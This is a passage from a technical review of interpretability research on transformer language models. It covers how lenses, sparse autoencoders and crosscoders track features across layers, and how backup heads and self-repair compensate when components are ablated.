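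Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that the 12 models need only e, a₂ and m₂ at the end. That goes slightly beyond the experiments they describe, which removed a₁ and m₁ separately, so either could have compensated for the loss of the other. A larger model also has many more layers that might read what earlier layers left behind.

### What the lens misses

Both lenses decode vectors into next-token predictions, so they can miss information the model represents for another purpose. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that models counting items encoded the count in directions that have little effect on the output logits. A probe on the average of the vectors at those items explained 99.7% of the variance in the count. The logit lens, applied to the same averaged vectors, gave the right number at most 23.4% of the time at any layer. Even at the position where the model had to answer,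 its best accuracy was 41.6%.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar gap for function vectors. Adding them to the stream changes which task the model performs, but the logit lens can't decode them. The paper also tests a trained lens, but it can only rescale and shift each dimension, so the paper doesn't show whether a full tuned lens, which can also rotate the vector, would do better.

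The tuned lens also misses some of the information that affects the model's output. When Belrose and colleagues removed directions from the vectors of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens also tended to most affect the model (a rank correlation of 0.89). But removing directions that hardly affected the lens still changed the model's output slightly.

The blind spot matters most for information stored at one position for use at another. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the token after "Merkel" is "is", so a perfect lens would show "is" there. The residual stream at "Merkel" could carry "speaks German" through 20 layers for a later position to read, and "German" might never come near the top of the lens's ranking.

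## Whether the same feature is stored at many layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find features that the logit lens misses, such as "speaks German" at "Merkel", because they learn their dictionary of directions from the vectors themselves. We could look for a feature in every layer's dictionary and count the layers where it appears, but the count depends on how we decide that two dictionary entries from different layers are the same feature.

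### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

For a vector h, an SAE computes a list of strengths f, one for each dictionary entry, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one entry, so ĥ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant vector. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most strengths at zero. One common way to do both is to minimize

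‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_i

where a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. TopK SAEs instead drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths for each vector.

The dictionary has far more entries than the vector has dimensions, so the same vector can sometimes be written in several ways. Suppose the stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries: "speaks German" with direction (1, 0), "heads a government" with (0, 1) and "German chancellor" with (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 2) at "Merkel" can be written as the first two entries at strength 2 each, or as the third alone at strength 2.83. Training favors the third entry because its penalty is 2.83 rather than 4. The entry for "speaks German" is then inactive at "Merkel", even though a probe could read the feature there.

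This happens in real SAEs too. Barez, Wu and colleagues call it feature absorption in their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In their example, an entry for words starting with S stays inactive on "short" because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of the S entry's direction.

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so they count a persistent feature once per layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Two features are present throughout five consecutive layers. From the third layer on, MLPs combine them into a third feature, which also persists. Separate SAEs then contain 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 entries for three features. A diagram of how the entries affect each other needs many arrows,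 most of which connect a feature to itself one layer later.

Matching the 13 entries afterward is difficult. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data with different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features are the same. Those two dictionaries describe the same layer, so if two neighboring layers' dictionaries match for only half of their entries, the mismatch may come from SAE training and not from the model.

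### One dictionary for every layer

A dictionary shared across layers avoids the matching problem. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating vectors from different layers as separate training examples. An entry that is active at layers 5 and 6 therefore has the same direction at both. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions, with 32 active entries per vector.

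Over 10 million tokens, most entries were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one layer, and the layer for a given entry could differ from token to token. The researchers had expected an entry to become active at some layer and stay active in the layers above.

To quantify this, they calculated how entry j's activity on token t is distributed over the layers:

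P(ℓ | t, j) = f_j(t,ℓ) / Σ f_j(t,ℓ′), with the sum running over all layers ℓ′

The variance of this distribution is zero if the entry is active at only one layer. An entry that is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 6 on another, with equal strength, has a variance of 0 for each token but 4 when the tokens are pooled. An entry that is equally active at layers 2 to 6 on both tokens has a variance of 2 for each token and 2 when pooled. The first entry therefore has the higher pooled variance, even though only the second persists across layers on the same token.

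Real dictionary entries mostly resembled the first. An entry's pooled variance averaged 54% to 88% of the total variance across all entries, depending on the model. Its variance on a single token was about 1% to 10% of its pooled variance.

These small percentages are compatible with some persistence across layers. In a 24-layer model, equal activity at all layers gives a variance of about 48. If an entry's pooled variance is 70% of that, and its single-token variance is 5% of its pooled variance, then its single-token variance is about 1.7. Equal activity at four or five neighboring layers would give about the same variance. The maps of single prompts suggest that the average combines many entries active at one layer with fewer that stay active across more layers.

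The method can also miss a feature that is still in the stream. Lawson and colleagues rescaled every vector to the same variance before passing it to the SAE. As with the logit lens, this rescaling shrinks a constant contribution more and more as the stream grows, so the feature can drop out of the 32 strongest entries even though no layer removed it.

Features might also persist but change direction, so that one feature needs different entries at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this by first passing each layer's vectors through a tuned lens, which translates them into something closer to the last layer's directions. The single-token percentages rose, as expected if some features had changed direction. But the pooled percentages fell to around 40%, and most entries were still active at few layers on any one prompt. They also found few pairs of entries with very similar directions,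 which is evidence against many slightly rotated duplicates but doesn't rule out features whose directions change a lot.

Within the Pythia family, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the pooled percentage broadly rose with model size, and the vectors at adjacent layers became more similar. But the share of layers at which an entry was active on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens did not rise. The rise in the pooled percentage is weak evidence that larger models keep a feature across more layers on any particular token, because the percentage can be high even if each entry is active at only one layer on any given token.

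In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) found limits to how many layers one dictionary can usefully cover. They trained SAEs on groups of similar layers in three Pythia models, excluding the last layer. A single dictionary for all the remaining layers reconstructed the vectors worst, whereas Lawson and colleagues found that a shared dictionary did about as well as separate ones. Dictionary size may explain the difference, since Lawson and colleagues used 64 entries per dimension and Ghilardi and colleagues used 16. A larger dictionary has more room for entries that are useful at only one layer.

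Sharing one dictionary across layers is also difficult because vectors from distant layers point in very different directions. In the models Ghilardi and colleagues studied, vectors from the most distant layers were nearly perpendicular, at 81 to 86 degrees apart on average. Sharing a dictionary only among similar layers reduced training compute by 43% to 54%, with a moderate loss of quality. Within a group, each dictionary entry tended to be most active at one layer and less active at neighboring layers. In larger models, this activity was spread more widely across layers.

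### Crosscoders and features that drift

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, allow a feature to have a different direction at every layer. A crosscoder reads the vectors h(ℓ) from all layers at one token position, computes a single list of strengths and uses it to rebuild every layer:

f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(ℓ)·h(ℓ) + b_enc), with the sum running over all layers ℓ

ĥ(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ)·f + b_dec(ℓ)

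If w_i(ℓ) is the direction of entry i at layer ℓ, training minimizes

Σ ‖h(ℓ) − ĥ(ℓ)‖² + λ·Σ f_i·‖w_i(ℓ)‖

where the first sum runs over layers, and the second over both entries and layers. The length ‖w_i(ℓ)‖, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the entry contributes to the reconstruction of layer ℓ.

A multi-layer SAE identifies a feature across layers by its direction, while a crosscoder identifies it by the tokens it is active on, whatever its direction. A crosscoder entry has only one strength per token, so it can't show the pattern that Lawson and colleagues found, in which a feature is active at, for example, layer 2 on one token and layer 6 on another. Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the layers' vectors into one long input, but gave this up partly because they could no longer plot how a feature's activity changed from layer to layer.

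Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of entries, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. They interpret this as evidence of considerable redundancy between layers, because one crosscoder entry can replace several SAE entries.

The crosscoder needs fewer entries, but each has weights for all 18 layers, so training one takes about 18 times as much computation as training an SAE entry. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. If both had trained on the same amount of text, this would mean that one crosscoder entry replaced about nine SAE entries. This estimate is rough because Lindsey and colleagues varied the length of training as well as the number of entries.

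Most crosscoder entries had their largest decoder norm at one layer. For some the norm then fell suddenly, but often it declined gradually, and many entries had substantial norms across most or all of the model. When the researchers limited each entry to a window of neighboring layers and widened that window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved steadily without leveling off. Features in this model therefore don't seem to span a typical number of layers.

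The entries' directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even across layers where the norm stayed high. Lindsey and colleagues call this feature drift and take it as a sign that the residual stream does more than passively carry features to later layers.

A second experiment suggests that MLPs are one cause. The team trained a crosscoder that read the stream just before an MLP and reconstructed both that input and the MLP's output. The entries fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. For entries in the last group, the direction before the MLP was on average only weakly similar to the direction in its output. So the MLP seems to write many of its input features back into the stream along new directions, much like the rewriting route described at the start of this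 report.

The original copy of a feature can remain even when its decoder direction drifts between layers. Suppose a feature has direction (1, 0) at layer 10, and layer 11 adds (0, 1) whenever the feature is active. The best decoder direction for layer 11 is then (1, 1), 45 degrees away from the first. But the original (1, 0) is still there in full, and a component that reads only the first number would read the same value as before. Drift therefore shows that layers add something related to the feature, but passive carrying could be happening at the same time. To find out, researchers would have to look for the old direction in the later layer.

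### Spread-out weights, narrow reading

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) argue in *fmxcoders* that crosscoders mostly fail to find features that span many layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 entries on eight consecutive middle layers of four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B, and compared two measures of how widely each entry spreads across those layers.

The first, norm coherence, is the sum of an entry's decoder norms at the eight layers divided by the largest of them. It ranges from 1 (the norm is nonzero at only one layer) to 8 (the norms are equal at all layers). In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7.

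The second, functional coherence, is based on the entry's input. The researchers replaced one layer's vector at a time with zeros in the crosscoder's input and measured the relative change in the entry's strength. They divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest one. Suppose zeroing one layer changes the strength by 90%, zeroing another changes it by 45%, and zeroing any of the other six changes it by 7.5%. The sum is 180%, and dividing by 90% gives a functional coherence of 2. The average in Pythia-410M was also roughly 2, so a typical entry depended mainly on one or two layers.

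The high norm coherence may partly result from the training method. Lindsey and colleagues penalized the sum of an entry's norms across layers, so the norm at each extra layer adds in full to the penalty. They note that one could instead penalize a single combined norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If an entry has norm 1 at one layer, giving it a norm of 0.1 at a second raises the penalty by 10% under the first rule but only 0.5% under the second. Demou and colleagues did not penalize norms and controlled sparsity by keeping only the largest strengths, so spreading an entry over more layers carried no penalty.

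*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. Crosscoders trained with a joint penalty or TopK had no features exclusive to one layer, but those trained with ReLU had some. The model and its vectors were the same in each case, so the amount of sharing depended on how the researchers trained the crosscoder.

The low functional coherence is also ambiguous, because the researchers hid layers from the crosscoder without changing the language model. If all eight layers held a perfect copy of a feature, the crosscoder could read it from any one of them and use it to reconstruct the other seven. The feature's norm coherence would then be 8 and its functional coherence 1. We would therefore expect heavy redundancy to produce a large gap between the two measures, but the same gap would appear if the feature existed at only one layer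 and was merely correlated with something else at the others.

Some of the entries with low functional coherence fit the redundancy explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, an entry that detected digits had a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. A token's embedding encodes whether it is a digit, and the residual stream carries the embedding upward, so this information could well be readable at all eight layers. By contrast, an entry for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9. Recognizing a place name can take several tokens and layers, and reading many layers may give a more reliable signal than reading one.

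### A crosscoder that reads more layers

Demou and colleagues proposed two changes to make entries span more layers. The first links an entry's weights at different layers, which an ordinary crosscoder learns independently. In their version, the weight for stream dimension j, entry i and layer ℓ comes from a product of three small matrices:

E(j,i,ℓ) = Tr(G₁(j)·G₂(i)·G₃(ℓ))

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal elements. All 16,384 entries share one matrix G₃(ℓ) per layer, which is only 27 by 7 in Pythia-410M. Updating an entry's matrix G₂(i) therefore changes that entry's weights at all eight layers at once.

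The second change hides layers during training. For each token, every layer has a 5% chance of being replaced by zeros in the input, so at least one of the eight layers is hidden for about a third of tokens. The crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight. An entry that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favors entries that can also get the information from other layers.

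Only the combination of masking and shared matrices raised average functional coherence in Pythia-410M from about 2 to about 4. The researchers suggest that masking pushes entries to read more layers, and that the shared matrices let them spread to layers they didn't already use.

The table shows how well the single best entry classified texts, averaged over six tasks such as identifying a language or the topic of a news article. Scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100.

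| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Shared matrices only | Shared matrices and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The repaired crosscoders did much better than the standard ones, but the version without masking did best on every model. Evidently, a crosscoder that reads from more layers doesn't necessarily represent concepts better. The results come from only one training run per version.

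When the researchers raised the masking rate from 0 to 10% in Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose from about 2 to about 4, while reconstruction error grew by only about 5%. That small increase in error may be the most useful result on whether features are copied across layers, because it would be surprising if each feature were readable at only one or two of the eight layers. It is therefore more likely that the standard crosscoder reads a feature from two of several usable layers than that only two are usable. However, the eight layers are next to each other and cover only a third of Pythia-410M's depth.

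### Matching features by direction

The alternative to a shared dictionary is to train a separate SAE at each place and match the entries afterward. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched entries by comparing their decoder directions, which requires no text. They took an entry from the dictionary for one layer's output and found the entry with the most similar direction in each of three other dictionaries: those for the previous layer's output, the current MLP's output and the current attention output.

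| Match in previous layer's output | Match in MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Close | None | Carried over from the previous layer |
| Close | Close | Carried over and also processed in this layer |
| None | Close | New in this layer |
| None | None | Not explained by direction |

To check these matches, the team ran text through Gemma 2 2B and recorded whether an entry's matches were active at the same time. In the first six of the 26 layers, entries often had no active match. From about layer 16, a growing share of entries were simply carried over, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. By this method, features persist most in the later layers.

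Removing the closest match from the model's vectors deactivated the later entry more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so similar direction is some evidence of a causal link. But removing one match had less effect when the entry had active matches in several places than when it had only one. Weakening the matches instead of removing them had a less than proportional effect, which the researchers attribute to other paths that still carried the information.

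How well a direction survives also depends on the kind of feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared entries that respond to a single token with entries that respond to several unrelated things. Between the first two layers, the similarity of single-token entries was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs of vectors, compared with 4.0 for the others. A token's identity is in the stream from the start and needs no context, so the stream may carry it forward passively. But even a weak similarity can be far above chance, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles.

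Comparing features' decoder directions misses many causal links between layers. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied how a feature in the residual stream and a feature in an MLP's output together produce a feature in the next layer's residual stream. In Pythia-160M, they identified 262,735 such triples between layers 7 and 8. When they removed the MLP feature, the resulting feature changed by at least two of its own standard deviations in 38,125 triples.

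In 88% of these strong cases, neither source had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the result, and in 62%, neither reached even 0.4. In Gemma 3 4B, the share below 0.7 was lower, at 54%, but the researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples in that model.

When the MLP feature's direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the result, removing the feature had a strong effect 70% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all triples. The links found by matching directions are therefore often real, but this method misses most real links.

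The 88% may include new features as well as missed copies. If an MLP combines "German" and "politician" into "chancellor", the result is a new feature, and we wouldn't expect its direction to match either source. When an entry has no close match in the previous layer, we can't tell from decoder directions whether the model computed a new feature or rewrote an old one along another direction.

### What counts as the same feature

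Suppose "speaks German" appears at layer 10 of the "Merkel" column and remains until layer 20, while its direction turns by 6 degrees per layer. By layer 20 it has turned by 60 degrees, which leaves a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the original. The number of features we count then depends on the rule:

| Two entries are the same feature if they | Features counted |
|---|---|
| belong to the same layer's dictionary | 11 |
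| have a similarity of at least 0.7 with the first layer at which the feature appears | 2 |
| have a similarity of at least 0.7 with the layer before | 1 |
| are active on the same tokens | 1 |

Under the second rule, the feature is the same up to layer 17 and then counts as a new one at layer 18, although nothing special happens at that layer. The model is identical in all four cases, and so is the information a well-trained probe could read at each layer.

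The last two rules agree here but can differ elsewhere. If a layer rewrites the feature in a completely new direction, the chain of matches between neighboring layers breaks, while a crosscoder can still use a single entry. But a crosscoder can also merge two different features that always occur together. For example, the vector at "Merkel" may identify only the name at layer 2, and "speaks German" may appear at layer 10. If both are active on the same tokens, one crosscoder entry can represent the name in the early layers and the language in the later ones, and we would then mistake a computation for a feature that persisted.

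The measurements are most consistent for neighboring layers, where shared dictionaries, crosscoders and matched directions all find substantial overlap. Claims that a feature spans most of a model rest mainly on crosscoders, which define sameness most loosely. Even a correct match across layers doesn't show how the copies arose. When a crosscoder entry grows stronger over several layers, one layer may have written the feature and the next amplified it, or MLPs in several layers may have computed parts of it in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues consider both possible and conclude that decoder norms can't distinguish between them.

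## When the same information is computed twice

A model can compute the same feature separately in two places, instead of computing it once and carrying it through the residual stream or attention. Tools that only read vectors can't distinguish these cases, so researchers remove one component and check whether another supplies the same result.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example comes from a task called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To do this, it must find the name that occurs only once and copy it to the last position. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced most of this behavior to 26 of those heads.

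Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others steer attention away from it. Three name-mover heads then attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name-mover heads also attend to the name but lower its score.

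Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averaged 3.56, which made the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. They then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name.

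The researchers picked the eight heads with the strongest direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name-mover heads. Their behavior in the intact model varied considerably. Four already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first mention of "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Name movers and backup heads can both read "Mary" from the same position, so the name still has one source. The model duplicates only the step that selects the name and copies it.

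### Direct and total effect

McGrath and colleagues use two measures of a component's importance that this kind of duplication pulls apart. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit, with the outputs of all other components held fixed. For an output vector o at the last position, it is

direct effect = w·o / σ

where w is the answer's direction in the output layer and σ is the number by which the final normalization divides the stream. The total effect is the drop in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let all later layers recompute.

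Ablating a component removes its direct contribution and can also break later components that relied on it, so we might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. When the total effect is smaller, something later in the model has made up part of the loss, which is called self-repair. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3.

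When researchers ablate one component, a second can respond in several ways. In the table, the first component adds 2 to the answer's logit before it is ablated. The last two rows follow a toy model by McGrath and colleagues.

| Second component | Its contribution, before and after | Answer's logit, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Standing duplicate: always adds 2 | 2, then 2 | 4, then 2 |
| Backup: adds 2 only if the first adds nothing | 0, then 2 | 2, then 2 |
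| Canceller: subtracts whatever the first adds | −2, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

The backup and the canceller both reduce the first component's total effect to zero, but only the backup supplies the answer. The canceller just stops lowering the answer's logit. The standing duplicate produces no self-repair, because the logit falls by the full 2 even though a complete copy of the answer remains. Self-repair therefore measures how much later parts of the model change, which is a poor guide to how many copies there are.

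### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects throughout a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time at the last position and recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation.

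In one example from "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the answer's logit much more than before. The contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. The paper calls this compensation by a later attention layer the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less.

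Together, these two responses produced the recovery of about 70% described earlier for middle layers. Attention did more of the compensating when the ablated layer was early, and the MLPs did more when it was late. For layer 23, nearly all of the response came from MLPs cancelling less. The response was also most predictable for this layer, whose direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

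The 70% includes both backup components taking over and other components cancelling less, so it isn't an estimate of how much information the model holds twice. It also covers only the effect on the answer's logit. Attention layer 18 may supply other features to later layers, and McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether layer 20 replaces those too. They suggest ablating several layers at once to find out.

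### Repair without a second copy

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how cancelling works in one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, head 7 of layer 10. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers its score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism explained 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

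The same mechanism produces self-repair when researchers ablate the name movers. The stream no longer predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads on this task. This part of the self-repair doesn't require a second copy of "Mary". The backup heads work by a different mechanism. They contribute little before the ablation and much more after it.

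In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten heads in the larger GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the name. Later parts of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and nearly all of the remaining 0.14 from the final normalization. The 0.51 may not all be backup, because it is the net change across those other heads and MLPs and can include MLPs that cancel less.

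Repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. In a smaller model, Pythia-410M, the same researchers rounded the weights of ten such heads to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda used more varied text than tests on names and facts, and a smaller intervention than ablating a whole layer. They ablated one head at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of several sizes, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used up to a million tokens from the Pile per model. A single head matters for only a small share of tokens, so they looked closely at the 2% where its direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair.

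The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the right token's logit on average. Even for the same head, later components could make up for the entire drop on one token and almost none of it on another, and sometimes the prediction improved. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor predictor of the repair on any single prompt.

Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so no component comes after these heads except the final normalization. It divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. If ablating a head shortens the stream, S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more:

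change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·(original logit) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect)

Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Normalization makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5, or 38%, even though no other component changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider this figure rough.

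The ablation method affects this share, so part of the measured repair can depend on what researchers substitute for a head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with one from other text shortened the residual stream on 91% of tokens, while replacing it with zeros shortened the stream on every token.

Some of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons. The last MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the single most helpful one restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been cancelling part of the head's output and cancelled less once the head was ablated. The most helpful neurons also varied from text to text, so those found on one prompt may not respond on the next. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

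### Why would a model repair itself?

The ability to withstand ablation seems like a waste of parameters, since no one ablates components of a language model in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, which randomly sets parts of a network to zero during training and so favors models that can work without them. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and can still withstand ablation, so dropout can't be necessary. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, a kind of natural dropout, but they call this conjecture.

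Rushing and Nanda raise the possibility that much of self-repair is a side effect. Ablation puts a model into internal states that text might never produce, and the model's response to them need not serve any purpose. Normalization is the clearest case because the repair results simply from rescaling its input.

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves a draft of the prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads can perform the same task, such as copying a name. The first to do so would also mark the task as done, which would keep later heads from repeating it. If researchers ablated the first head, the mark would be missing and a later head would perform the task.

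Some evidence supports this hypothesis. In ordinary text, backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the earlier version of the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying the name. But previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to everything a model does.

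Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, in steps. At λ = 1 the neuron kept its normal value, at −1 it took its value from a matching statement with the opposite truth, and at 0 it sat halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons or parts of heads) contributed to the verdict:

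E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the contribution at the halfway point, and γ is the slope. If a component switched on only after a loss, its response would stay flat at first and then rise. The measured responses were close to straight lines, and 68 of the 81 directions had a slope clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, so they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at two strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

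Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these components are counterweights, which always oppose the signal, and that an ablation only lifts that opposition. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but they don't rule out a backup that responds gradually. A component that contributes 1 − λ also follows a straight line with a negative slope, and it adds nothing in the intact model (λ = 1) and 1 at the halfway point. The value at λ = 1 therefore distinguishes a counterweight from a gradual backup. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one per model, do oppose the verdict at λ = 1, so they are cancellers.

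They also tested the "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. This alone doesn't show that the backup heads among them oppose the name in the intact model. The 52 counterweights may not be typical, since the researchers chose directions whose associated words were about truth or falsity.

Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that replacing a neuron's value with its opposite may not shorten the residual stream vector as much as removing a head's output does.

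### Standing duplicates and dormant backups

A completely dormant backup looks just like an irrelevant component in the intact model, because ablating either one changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, separate them by ablating each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them:

growth = (effect of ablating the head without the name movers) − (effect with them)

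An irrelevant head has zero growth, and a dormant backup has large growth. Gong and colleagues ranked every head except the name movers by growth to see whether the eight known backups came out on top. A backup ranked above a non-backup head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%, and chance would give 50%.

The growth also depended on which heads were removed. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking favored the backups only about 40% of the time. So the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

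But growth alone can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a duplicate that is always active. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either one succeeds. Ablating either circuit changes nothing while the other is present, so each has a large growth even though both are always active. A third measurement distinguishes these cases by removing the first component and freezing the second at its output in the intact model. Freezing prevents the repair if the second component compensates only after the first is removed, but has no effect if it was already supplying the information.

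| Second component | Ablating it in the intact model | Growth after the first is gone | Freezing it after the first is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | no effect | none | no effect |
| Standing duplicate, contributions add up | lowers the answer | none | no effect |
| Standing duplicate, either one is enough | no effect | large | no effect |
| Dormant backup | no effect | large | lowers the answer |
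| Canceller | raises the answer | negative | lowers the answer |

By this test, the backup heads in GPT-2 small do compensate for the loss of the name movers. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and freezing the eight backups reduced it by a further 0.57. When they fixed the normalization scales at their values from the intact run, the backups still showed about 80% of their growth, so rescaling can't explain most of the response.

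But the backups were already partly active in the intact model. Their combined direct effect was 0.57 before the removal and 1.68 after it, so about a third of their final contribution was duplication that already existed. The eight heads may also differ from one another in this respect, since only half of them resembled name movers to begin with.

Freezing the backups caused a drop of only 0.57, though their direct effect had risen by 1.11, presumably because other components again made up part of the difference. Freezing the eight heads whose direct effect rose most, some of which are not on Wang and colleagues' list, caused a drop of 0.90. This suggests that the list omits heads that take part in the repair.

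This circuit may be unusually tidy. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, Gong and colleagues also compared growth with the repair each head carried. The two were positively related in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Several sets of layers for one fact

In the "Mary" circuit, the answer is a name already in the text, and the duplicate components copy it. With "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model must also produce a fact that the text doesn't contain. Hochman and colleagues tested whether different sets of layers can produce the same fact at the name. They changed only the vectors at the name, unlike experiments that delete whole layers.

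They first found the point where the name needs no more processing, using the copying test described earlier, which they call lock.

They then used a second operation, called isolate, to look for layers below that point that the model could do without. They ran the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". To test whether layers 4 and 8 are enough, for example, they would feed Merkel's embedding straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. At the skipped layers, they would give the name's position the vectors from the Gates run, so any later token that reads from that position at those layers gets Gates's vectors. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's vectors at the skipped layers.

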